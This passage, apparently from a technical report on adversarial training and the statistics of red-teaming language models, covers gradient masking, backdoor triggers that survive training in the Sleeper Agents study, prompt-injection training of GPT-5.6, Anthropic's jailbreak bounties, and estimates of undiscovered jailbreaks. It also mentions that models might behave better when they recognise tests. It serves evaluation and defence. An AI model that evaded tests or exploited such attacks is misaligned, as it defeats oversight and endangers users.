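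Outside such small cases, nobody knows $M$, but a developer can use a stronger attacker's result instead. The gain under the stronger attack equals the gain under the weaker attack minus the growth in the gap between the two attacks' results. Gowal and colleagues report figures for this comparison. They trained classifiers of small colour photographs in the same way except for the score that the attack tried to raise during training. That score was either cross-entropy (the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability) or the margin (how far the highest-scoring wrong label is ahead of the correct one). They tested each classifier with a weaker attack of 40 steps and with a stronger combination of attacks.

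| Training images | Score the training attack raised | Accuracy, weaker attack | Accuracy, stronger attack | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard set | Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
| Standard set | Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |
| With extra images | Cross-entropy | 61.46% | 58.41% | 3.05 |
| With extra images | Margin | 61.53% | 55.18% | 6.35 |

On the standard set, switching from cross-entropy to the margin raised accuracy by 0.85 points under the weaker attack but lowered it by 2.01 points under the stronger one. A developer who tested with only the weaker attack would have chosen the worse training method. The drop is probably not due to chance, since accuracy under the stronger attack varied by only about 0.23 points across ten repeats of the cross-entropy training.

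Gowal and colleagues attribute this to *gradient masking*, in which training changes a network so that its gradients no longer lead a search to the remaining failures. They saw a larger gap with a training method called MART, where one network's accuracy was 71.08% under a 20-step attack and 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

Training against a very weak attack can fail completely. Mądry and colleagues trained networks against an attack that changes each image in a single large step. Such an attack produces a narrow range of images. The networks learned to handle those images specifically but had no resistance to projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many smaller steps.

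A stronger attack can show that the gap has grown but can't rule this out, because its result is also only a lower bound on how bad the true worst-case prompt is.

### Danskin's theorem

It isn't obvious that lowering the score of one prompt should lower the maximum over all of them. The usual justification is a theorem that Danskin published in 1967. If a single prompt $x^*(\theta)$ has the highest score, and the score changes smoothly with the parameters, then under mild conditions on the prompt set

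$$\nabla_\theta M(\theta) = \nabla_\theta h_\theta(x^*(\theta)).$$

The developer can treat the worst prompt as fixed when computing the gradient. Changing the parameters could also change which prompt is worst, but this doesn't affect the gradient. If the inputs are continuous, like pixel values, the score is flat at its peak, so a slight shift in the worst input has almost no effect on the score. If the prompts form a finite list, the worst one scores higher than the next by some margin, and it stays the worst until the parameters have changed enough to close that margin.

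*Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (Razaviyayn, Huang and colleagues, 2020) states the theorem for scores that are strongly concave in the input, meaning they have one rounded peak. Neural network scores generally have many peaks. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that their networks also have kinks, where the gradient jumps, and that their search finds only approximate maxima. They relied instead on the observation that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. But that loss is only the highest their search found, so its fall doesn't by itself show that the true maximum fell.

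They got better evidence by restarting PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses clustered closely with no outliers, so PGD was unlikely to be missing a large share of the worst cases on those images. As they say, this result doesn't rule out isolated maxima with much higher loss. If only one starting point in a million led to such a maximum, 100,000 restarts would miss it about 90% of the time.

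A poor search can stop training altogether. Liang and colleagues give an example with one parameter $\theta$ and one input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$:

$$h_\theta(x) = \max(\theta x,\, 0)^2.$$

At $\theta = 1$, the worst input is $x = 1$, with a score of 1. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ there is 2, so a training step on that input would move $\theta$ towards 0, where every input scores 0. But a gradient search that starts anywhere from $x = -1$ to $x = 0$ stops immediately, because the score is 0 throughout that half of the range. It returns an input with a score and gradient of 0, so training leaves $\theta$ at 1 and the developer sees a perfect score of 0, although the true maximum is still 1.

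An exact search isn't always enough either. Latorre et al. (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that a step computed at a worst-case input can raise the maximum, however small the step. Their counterexample contradicts a corollary of Danskin's theorem in Mądry and colleagues' paper. The problem arises when several inputs tie for worst. Suppose a model has two parameters, both currently 0, and two prompts with the scores

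$$h_A = 0.6 + 2\theta_1 + \theta_2, \qquad h_B = 0.6 - 2\theta_1 + \theta_2.$$

The search returns A, which is correct because both prompts have the maximum score of 0.6. A training step of size $\eta$ against A lowers its score to $0.6 - 5\eta$ but raises B's to $0.6 + 3\eta$, so the maximum score rises. A step of the same size that uses the average of the two gradients lowers both scores to $0.6 - \eta$.

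Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties cause the same problem when the step is large enough. If B had started at 0.59, a step of 0.01 against A would have raised B to 0.62. A language model may have many prompts that score close to its maximum, and a developer who trains on one at a time could continue for a long time without lowering the maximum.

Latorre et al. propose finding several bad inputs for each example and computing the combination of their gradients that lowers the maximum fastest. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a version for text models. In an experiment with photographs, the method improved robustness faster than ordinary PGD training early on. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks that use both rectified linear units and batch normalisation, a common combination, and Latorre et al. say current theory can't explain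 this. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to whether training will work, since training can fail when the search is exact and often works when the theorem's conditions don't hold.

### When a guarantee does carry over

Suppose the developer knows that, on the trained model, the search always comes within $\delta$ of the true maximum. Then

$$M \le m + \delta.$$

If the search finds nothing above 0.02 and $\delta$ is 0.03, the true maximum is at most 0.05. This bound holds regardless of how the developer trained the model or whether training had finished.

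The same condition limits how far the trained model, $\hat\theta$, can be from the best one available, $\theta^*$. If training has brought the found maximum to within $\kappa$ of the lowest value that any parameters would give, then

$$M(\hat\theta) \le m(\hat\theta) + \delta \le m(\theta^*) + \kappa + \delta \le M(\theta^*) + \kappa + \delta.$$

The last step holds because the found maximum never exceeds the true one, so an inexact search adds at most $\delta$ to the bound. Making $\kappa$ small is a separate problem. Razaviyayn and colleagues describe a result that, under suitable conditions, if every search comes within a fixed distance of the maximum, training reaches an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the parameters barely lower the maximum. A very different set of parameters might still have a much lower maximum.

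The difficulty is to know $\delta$. A detection rate from before training may be out of date, so the developer needs a proof about the trained model. One is available if the score is concave in the input, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so for any input $y$ and any stopping point $x$,

$$h(y) \le h(x) + \nabla_x h(x)\cdot(y - x).$$

If the gradient where the search stops has length 0.01 and no two allowed inputs are more than 2 apart, no input can score more than 0.02 above the one the search found, so the search also yields a valid $\delta$ of 0.02.

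Harm scores aren't concave, but a penalty can make the search problem concave. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi used this idea in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2018). In a version for a single input, the attacker maximises the score minus a charge for moving away from the original input $x$:

$$\varphi(x) = \max_y\left[h(y) - \gamma\,\|y - x\|^2\right].$$

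If the gradient of $h$ changes at a rate of at most $L$, the expression in brackets is concave once $\gamma$ is at least $L/2$, and a search can maximize it to a known precision. By the definition of $\varphi$, every input within distance $\rho$ of $x$ then scores at most $\varphi(x) + \gamma\rho^2$. With $L = 10$ and $\gamma = 5$, the term $\gamma\rho^2$ is 0.0125 at a distance of 0.05. At a distance of 0.5 it is 1.25, which makes the limit useless because it exceeds the highest possible harm score. The guarantee is therefore useful only for small changes to the inputs of smooth models, and swapping one word for another is usually too large a change.

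Another way to make the search exact is to limit it to a short list of attackers. Razaviyayn and colleagues describe training on each image against the most damaging of $K$ weak attackers, such as gradient searches. The maximum of $K$ numbers is easy to compute, and the method has a proof of convergence. On handwritten digits, it kept 95.17% accuracy under a PGD attack, compared with 91.41% for the method of Mądry and colleagues. But the proof covers only those $K$ attackers, so it sets no limit on what another attacker could find.

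In *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (2017), Chen, Lucier and colleagues assume an *approximate oracle*, a training procedure that takes any weighted list of scenarios and returns a model whose average loss is within a factor $\alpha$ of the best possible. The developer trains a model, puts more weight on the scenarios where it does badly, trains another, and repeats. If the developer then picks one of these models at random, its expected loss in the worst scenario is within roughly the same factor of the best achievable. The guarantee allows for imperfect training, but again covers only scenarios on the list.

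*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) also gives learning-theory results for developers who can call on an attacker without knowing in advance what the attacker is allowed to do. A simple argument shows how such a guarantee can work. Suppose one of $K$ candidate models behaves correctly on every prompt, and the developer's system follows the majority vote of the candidates. Whenever the attacker finds a prompt on which the system fails, at least half of the remaining candidates must have failed on it, and the developer removes them. The correct model is never removed, so the attacker can succeed at most $\log_2 K$ times.

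If the attacker always finds a failure when one exists, its first unsuccessful search proves that the system has none left. An imperfect attacker may stop while failures remain, so its unsuccessful search gives the developer a guarantee only against that attacker. The process could also be very long for a language model. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored in 16 bits each, has at most $2^{112{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the argument allows up to 112 billion successful attacks before the process ends.

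### Failures that training left in place

Without a known $\delta$, the evidence has to come from testing trained models with attacks they weren't trained on. The results for image classifiers depend on how different the new attack is. One of Mądry and colleagues' networks, trained against 7-step PGD, was 50.0% accurate under the same attack and 45.8% accurate under 20-step PGD, so it kept most of its robustness against a longer search of the same kind.

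A model trained to resist one kind of change often isn't robust to another. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) limits its claim about how well adversarial training works to tests with the type of change used in training. Liang and colleagues tested two classifiers with an attack that limits the total change across an image's pixels. One classifier had trained against changes measured by straight-line distance. The other had trained against changes measured by how different the images look, a method whose developers had claimed that it protects against unseen attacks. Both classifiers fell to 0% accuracy. Liang and colleagues suggest that the network learns to handle the patterns of change it sees in training, and that different attacks produce different patterns.

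In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested adversarial training on language models with a planted trigger. They used another language model to write prompts that drew out the bad behaviour without the trigger, then trained against those prompts. The behaviour almost disappeared on the red-team prompts, but the real trigger still set it off. The found maximum fell while the true maximum hardly moved, so the gap grew by nearly the whole measured improvement. The researchers could see this only because they knew the trigger. The result shows that training can hide a failure, but training on other prompts may be less likely to remove a deliberately planted trigger than an ordinary weakness.

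Weaknesses that nobody planted can also survive adversarial training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) studied programs that play Go better than any human but lose to opponents trained to exploit them. The paper tested several defences, including repeated rounds of adversarial training. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program. Each new attacker had the advantage of training against the finished defence.

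Adversarial training can still make failures harder to find. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to filter out story continuations in which someone gets hurt. They paid people to find injuries that the classifier missed, some of them using software that helped them edit the text, and added these examples to the training data. People then needed longer to find a new failure, though they still found some. The longer search time isn't evidence that the worst remaining text is less harmful, because it doesn't measure how harmful the failures are.

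There is also evidence that training can protect against attacks longer than those it used. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained language models against short added strings and found that longer ones also succeeded less often afterward. A developer can therefore sometimes train against a search that takes less compute than the one it expects to face. The result doesn't cover rewordings or conversations, because the longer attacks were also added strings.

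### How far GPT-5.6's robustness extends

OpenAI's work on GPT-5.6 is a much larger test of whether robustness generalises. Wallace and colleagues trained the model using reinforcement learning that included prompt injections by GPT-Red, the automated attacker that had outperformed human red-teamers. They kept some of the attacks and tasks out of training.

The researchers measured how often each attack in a set succeeded against a defending model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half, so that the test would be harder than the training. They also withheld from training one dataset from each broad type of task, such as web search, and all tasks in which the model works as a coding agent. During training, the share of withheld attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted rose above 50% in every group and reached 89% in the best.

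None of the test attacks were in the training data, so these figures show that training did more than teach the model to recognise particular prompts. They are much weaker evidence about the worst case. Each figure is an average over attacks, and even in the best group about 11% of attempts counted as failures. Some of those may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score. But if even one of the failures came from an attack that works reliably, the found maximum is still close to 1. Training may have made successful attacks much rarer without lowering the success rate of the strongest one.

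GPT-5.6 is also more robust than earlier models when the attacker can adapt. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack each model from GPT-5.3 onwards in the scenarios of the 2025 competition, and let it try out its attacks. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. The test left out the protections OpenAI puts around its models, so the rate in real use could be lower.

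It could also be higher because GPT-Red, the attacker in this test, had also supplied the attacks in GPT-5.6's training, although the test scenarios were new to the model. A model that had learned to resist GPT-Red's usual strategies would do well on this test even if another attacker could find prompts that work. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the competition, and the one apparent success was a grading error. But those people had been attacking other models and could not revise their attacks after seeing GPT-5.6's replies.

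Comparisons between released models can't isolate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks. On one class of attack that GPT-Red had discovered, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attempts and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%, but the two models differ in many other ways. In a smaller experiment that gives better evidence, Wallace and colleagues trained a defending model against each of three types of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its attacks first, and a model that learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the third type was the most robust on tests kept out of training.

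Training an attacker and defender together risks making them cycle through strategies instead of converging. Razaviyayn and colleagues illustrate this with the score $xy$, where one player adjusts $x$ to lower it and the other adjusts $y$ to raise it. If both take small gradient steps, they spiral away from the solution at zero. The equivalent for a language model would be a defender that forgets how to resist old attacks as it learns to resist new ones. Wallace and colleagues checked for a related problem in the attacker by testing its later versions against earlier defenders. The later versions were almost always better at breaking them, so the attacker, at least, was not forgetting what it had learned.

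The same experiment is a reason for caution about the 4% figure. The attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then switched to others. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, but not GPT-5.6, so its result is like that of a Go attacker never trained against the new defence. Wallace and colleagues plan to keep training stronger attackers, and one trained against GPT-5.6 would better test how much of the improvement is real. If it also failed, that would be stronger evidence that the true maximum had fallen, though still not proof.

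## What random sampling of prompts can establish

A developer that cannot find the worst prompt can still estimate how common bad prompts are in a known distribution by testing prompts drawn from it at random.

### When every test comes back clean

Suppose a random prompt has probability $p$ of drawing a harmful answer. The chance that $n$ independent prompts all draw harmless answers is $(1-p)^n$, so a long clean run is unlikely unless $p$ is small. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

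$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 in $3/n$ comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 500 clean prompts, the exact limit is 0.597% and the approximation gives 0.6%. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the limit is about $4.6/n$. For any model, the chance that a red team gets a clean run and reports a 95% limit below the true rate is at most 5%.

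Statisticians call the approximation the *rule of three*. Drug developers use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects before trusting a count of zero. For a red team, that thoroughness depends on the judge. If the judge catches only a share $s$ of harmful answers, the limit rises to about $3/(sn)$. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier caught 27 of 48 harmful answers, a rate that would raise the limit for 500 prompts from 0.6% to about 1.1%.

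The formula also requires independent prompts, but many test sets consist of variations on a few templates. Suppose 520 prompts come from 26 templates, with 20 versions of each. If all versions of a template succeed or fail together, the red team has in effect run 26 tests, and the limit is 10.9% instead of 0.57%. Most cases are less extreme. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint by Kaur, a researcher at the security vendor APIsec, discusses them. If each template has 25 prompts and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the test set provides about as much information as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size.

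A red team must also decide whether to count prompts or answers. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports that 4 of 328 test prompts drew an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of harmful answers, which matters more to users.

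### The highest of N random scores

The same reasoning works when no score is exactly zero. Let $t$ be the score that marks off the worst share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution. The found maximum is below $t$ only if all $N$ random prompts miss that worst share, which happens with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Otherwise, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the distribution scores above the found maximum. To be able to claim this with confidence $1-\delta$, the red team needs

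$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is $4.6052/0.0010005 \approx 4{,}602.9$, so 4,603 prompts are enough. If the highest of 4,603 scores is 0.02, the red team can say with 99% confidence that at most one prompt in a thousand from that distribution scores above 0.02. This assumes the red team knows each prompt's true score.

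This result comes from control engineering, where an engineer may want to know how badly a controller can perform when the properties of the machine it controls are uncertain. Finding the worst combination of properties is often NP-hard, so Tempo, Bai and Dabbene (1997), in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, calculated how many random combinations to test instead. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, showed that the formula needs no assumption about how the scores are distributed. If scores vary continuously, the formula gives the smallest number of samples that achieves the stated confidence. If many prompts have the same score, as they would for a model that almost always refuses, the true confidence can be higher than the stated one.

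If a red team treats its highest score as an outlier and reports the second-highest instead, it can be less confident that few prompts score above the reported value. Chen and Zhou's more general formula gives about 94% confidence that at most 0.1% of the distribution scores above the second-highest of 4,603 scores, compared with 99% for the highest.

The formula does not depend on the size of the prompt set, so the 4,603 prompts are enough whether $X$ contains ten thousand prompts or $10^{67}$. A grid over 20 dimensions, by contrast, took $10^{20}$ tests. *Probabilistic solutions to some NP-hard matrix problems* (Vidyasagar and Blondel, 2001) makes the same comparison between random sampling and grids.

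### What the limit leaves out

Sampling needs so few tests because the theorem limits only the share of prompts that are worse than the found maximum, not how much worse they are. There are roughly $4 \times 10^{67}$ strings of 15 tokens, so 0.1% of them is still $4 \times 10^{64}$ strings, and every one of those could score 1. In the earlier set of 10,000 prompts with a single bad one, 4,603 independent random draws would miss the bad prompt about 63% of the time.

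Rare high-scoring prompts may not matter much for users who mean no harm. If at most 0.1% of their prompts score above 0.02, the average score is at most about 0.021, even if every prompt in that 0.1% scores 1. But an attacker can submit one of those prompts deliberately, however rare it is in the distribution.

The difference between the two cases depends on how far the distribution of real prompts, $P$, departs from the distribution that the red team sampled, $Q$. Suppose no prompt is more than $c$ times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$. Then any set of bad prompts $A$ satisfies

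$$P(A) \le c\,Q(A).$$

If no prompt is more than $c = 10$ times as likely in real use as under the red team's distribution $Q$, an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate under $Q$ becomes a limit of 1% in real use. For an attacker who always sends the same prompt $x$, $c$ is $1/Q(x)$. If the red team drew strings of 15 tokens uniformly, $c$ is about $4 \times 10^{67}$, which makes the limit useless.

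Vidyasagar and Blondel give an example where even unlimited sampling would fail. They ask whether any matrix, or table of numbers, in a given range is singular, that is, has no inverse. Singular matrices may exist throughout the range, but a uniform random draw has probability zero of hitting one, just as two random decimals have probability zero of being exactly equal. They therefore ask instead whether any matrix in the range is within a set tolerance of being singular.

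Choosing $Q$ is a problem in itself because the estimated probability depends on it. For this reason, Bai, Tempo and Fu asked in *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* what distribution would be reasonable for uncertain machines. The uniform distribution is a poor choice for prompts, since almost all random strings of tokens are nonsense.

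Published test sets don't match ordinary use either. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a measure of shared wording, prompts within the test sets had an average similarity of 0.18 to each other but only 0.057 to the real queries. Without some further argument, a clean result on these sets is therefore weak evidence about ordinary users. It might be better evidence about attackers, whose prompts could be closer to the test sets, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle this.

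### How far a clean test should change the estimate

A confidence limit doesn't show how strongly a clean result favours one view of a model over another. Kaur measures this with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the model has a high harm rate divided by its probability if the rate is lower. AdvBench has 520 prompts. If the rates in question are 0.1% and 0.05%, and the prompts behave like independent draws, the ratio for a clean run is

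$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} \approx 0.77.$$

A developer who initially thought the two failure rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one only from 50% to about 43.5%. The evidence is weak partly because the two rates are close together. But even if the alternative is a model that never fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.59, and the probability falls only to 37%.

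The table gives the number of clean prompts a developer needs at different harm rates. The last three columns compare each rate with a rate half as high.

| Harm rate | To rule it out at 95% confidence | To halve its odds | To cut its odds tenfold | To cut its odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
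| 0.001% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

AdvBench is therefore large enough to give good evidence about harms that occur in 1% of answers, but far too small for rare ones. Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the most that a developer could feasibly run. A clean run of that size halves the odds only for harm rates above

$$\frac{\ln 2}{100{,}000 \times 0.5} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-5},$$

or 1.4 in 100,000. The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption, and a developer with enough computation could exceed it. Ten million clean prompts would bring the boundary down to 1.4 in ten million, which is still about 140 harmful answers a day for a service with a billion daily prompts. To go further without more tests, a developer has to extrapolate from the scores it has, with assumptions about rare prompts.

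A single failure can be evidence for a lower harm rate, even though a confirmed failure proves that a bad prompt exists. With 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate produces 5.2 failures on average, and a model with a 0.5% rate produces 2.6. Exactly one failure is therefore about 7 times as likely at the lower rate.

### When a failed attack is evidence

Kaur extends the argument from fixed test sets to attackers that adapt. Let $q_1$ be the chance that an attack campaign succeeds if the model is unsafe, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds if the model is safe enough to release. ($q_0$ need not be zero, because an acceptable model may still fail occasionally.) A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

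$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}.$$

If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, one failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of 9. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 clean prompts to cut the odds as much when comparing rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If $q_0$ is 0.85 instead, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third, and five failed campaigns together provide less evidence than one does when $q_0$ is 0.1. If $q_1$ and $q_0$ are equal, a failed campaign provides no evidence. A high attack success rate on unsafe models is therefore not enough to show that a red team's failure is informative.

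A campaign's detection rate on planted failures is one estimate of $q_1$. According to Kaur, AI companies often build models they know are unsafe but almost never report how often their attacks on these models succeed. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because the developer needs a model it already knows is acceptable. The estimate of $q_1$ can be too high for the model under test if that model recognises tests and behaves better during them.

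These formulas treat the whole campaign as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the replies to the ones before, has made one attempt to break the model. Counting those messages as a hundred independent prompts in the rule of three would make the result look far stronger than it is.

### Counting people instead of prompts

With several red-teamers, the rule of three can apply to people. If 200 of them attack a model and none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of such people is

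$$1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%.$$

The calculation depends only on whether each person succeeded. People can adapt, follow hunches and use any prompts they like, so the limit covers skilled search, which a random sample of prompts cannot do.

The limit holds only if the red-teamers work independently and resemble a random sample of the people who might attack the model, with similar skill and time. In practice, the most capable attackers may not sign up, and people who share ideas tend to fail together. The limit is also fairly high for a model with many users. If 10,000 similar people tried, up to about 150 might succeed. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, nearly 30,000 red-teamers would have to fail.

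Anthropic ran two exercises in quick succession that give a rough test of this method. In the private one, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested a prototype of the filters that Anthropic later developed further in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's summary, 183 people actively participated over two months. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it, with a central estimate of 4,720.

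No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers about as detailed as the unrestricted model's, nobody got more than six. With no successes among 183 people, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 1.6%. One report looked like a success but relied on a software error that let some text through after the filter had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count it, which is reasonable for a test of the filter. For a test of the whole system, counting it would raise the limit to about 2.6%.

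In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight levels, all about chemical weapons (VentureBeat, *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*). The Decoder (2025) reported that someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. According to Anthropic's final figures, four of 339 active participants passed every level and one found a universal jailbreak.

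Those are success rates of 1.2% and 0.3%, both below the 1.6% limit from the private trial. The limit held, but the absence of a universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours did not mean that none would appear, and one did within days. Counting hours gives a similar result. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, 3,000 hours without success limit the rate to about one per 1,000 hours, which allows for up to 3.7 successes in 3,700 hours.

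The comparison is only rough. The prototype refused far more requests than Anthropic's later versions, which probably made it harder to break. The questions, time allowed, rewards and participants also differed. If the public success rate had been 5%, it would have been hard to tell whether the limit had failed or the demonstration was easier to break.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has found

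A developer that fixes every kind of failure its red team finds will want to know how many other kinds there are. Suppose the red team has 60 successful attacks and sorts them by how they work, and nine kinds turn up exactly once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind is

$$\frac{\text{kinds seen once}}{\text{successes}} = \frac{9}{60} = 15\%.$$

To see why, we can set aside one of the 60 successes and check whether the other 59 include its kind. They won't for nine of the 60, whose kinds turned up only once. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to facts that follow no pattern. They expect that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training data appear there only once, the model will make up at least 20% of birthdays before any further training.

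The estimate assumes that the next success comes from the same source as the earlier ones. Red-teamers who find a trick that works may use it repeatedly, which adds successes but no new kinds and makes the estimate too low. A bonus for originality makes it too high. Once the developer trains the model on the 60 successes, the estimate no longer applies, because the old kinds may stop working, in which case a larger share of any remaining successes will be new.

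The estimated chance that the next successful input will be of a new kind also depends on what counts as a kind. In the contests that Jain and colleagues ran, no two successful inputs were identical, so treating each input as its own kind would put the estimate at 100%. Sorting the same inputs into two or three broad strategies could lower it to zero. The red team should therefore fix its categories before it sees the results.

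Even a good estimate covers only what these attackers are likely to find next. The 15% could belong to one undiscovered kind or to a thousand, and the estimate doesn't measure how harmful they are. A kind that accounts for one success in a thousand has a 94% chance of not appearing among 60 successes.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

If two searches attack the same model, the overlap between their results gives an estimate of the total number of failures. Suppose search A finds 40 failures and search B finds 30, with 20 on both lists. A found two-thirds of the failures on B's list. If A was equally likely to find every failure, whether or not B had found it, then A's 40 are about two-thirds of the total:

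$$\hat{T} = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60.$$

The two searches together found 50 different failures, so about ten remain undiscovered. Ecologists use this method, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked animals turn up in a later catch.

The estimate is too low if the same failures are easy for both searches to find. For example, suppose each search has an 80% chance of finding each of a model's 50 easy failures and a 5% chance of finding each of its 100 hard ones. On average, each search finds 45 failures, and about 32 are on both lists. The estimate is then about 63, although the true number is 150. Failures that neither search can find have no effect on the estimate. If the searches specialise in different failures, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Red teams also have to decide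 when two failures are the same, which is harder than deciding whether two sightings are of the same animal.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, provide data to try this on. They ran two versions of an automated search that repeatedly writes variations on promising prompts and discards the rest. One version kept the prompts that a judge rated highest. The other kept the prompts for which harmful continuations had the highest total probability, even if the model actually refused. They ran each version 120 times per target model and recorded which runs ended in a successful jailbreak. The counts below come from their published percentages, and the last column applies the capture-recapture formula.

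| Target model | Judge-guided successes | Probability-guided successes | Both | At least one | Estimated total, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77 | 88 | 67 | 98 | 101 |
| Mistral-7B | 79 | 75 | 65 | 89 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 46 | 24 | 62 | 77 |

On every model, each search succeeded in some runs where the other failed. Using both helped most on Qwen2.5-7B, where it raised the success rate from 38% for the better search alone to 52%. Some of this gain may come simply from searching twice, since repeating either search would probably have produced some new successes.

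For Qwen2.5-7B, the formula suggests that a jailbreak was possible in about 77 of the 120 runs and that the two searches missed 15 of those. But the same counts could arise if a jailbreak was possible in all 120 runs and some requests were harder for both searches. This is quite plausible because the searches used the same attacking model and differed only in which prompts they kept.

Another experiment by Kapoor and colleagues suggests that the estimate is too low. They put harmful requests into 18 fixed jailbreak templates and sampled 100 answers to each combination. For every request they tested on Qwen2.5-7B, a judge flagged at least one answer as harmful. This doesn't prove that all the requests can succeed, because with 1,800 answers per request, even an accurate judge would probably flag some harmless answers by mistake.

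## Predicting many attempts from few

Attackers and users can make far more attempts than a red team can. Without further assumptions, a random sample of n tests provides little information about failures much rarer than 1 in n. Forecasters extrapolate to these rarer failures by assuming that they continue a pattern in the red team's existing results.

Researchers have forecast both ASR@N, which depends on repeated attempts at the same goals, and worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ different prompts. The two are easy to confuse but need separate forecasts, because an attacker who keeps trying can push ASR@N close to 100% even if no single prompt works more than 1% of the time.

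### Repeated attempts at the same goals

If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability $\theta$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-\theta)^N$. If $\theta$ were 5% for every goal, ASR@100 would be 99.4%. But some goals are much harder than others. If $\theta$ is 10% for half the goals and 0.01% for the rest, the average is still about 5%, but ASR@100 is only 50.5%. Nearly all growth in ASR beyond 100 attempts has to come from the harder half.

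Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, therefore let $\theta$ vary across goals. They assume that it follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1, with density proportional to $\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$. Averaging the chance of failure over this distribution gives

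$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\theta)^N\big] = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large $N$, the last ratio is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, so

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - C\,N^{-\alpha}, \qquad C = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}.$$

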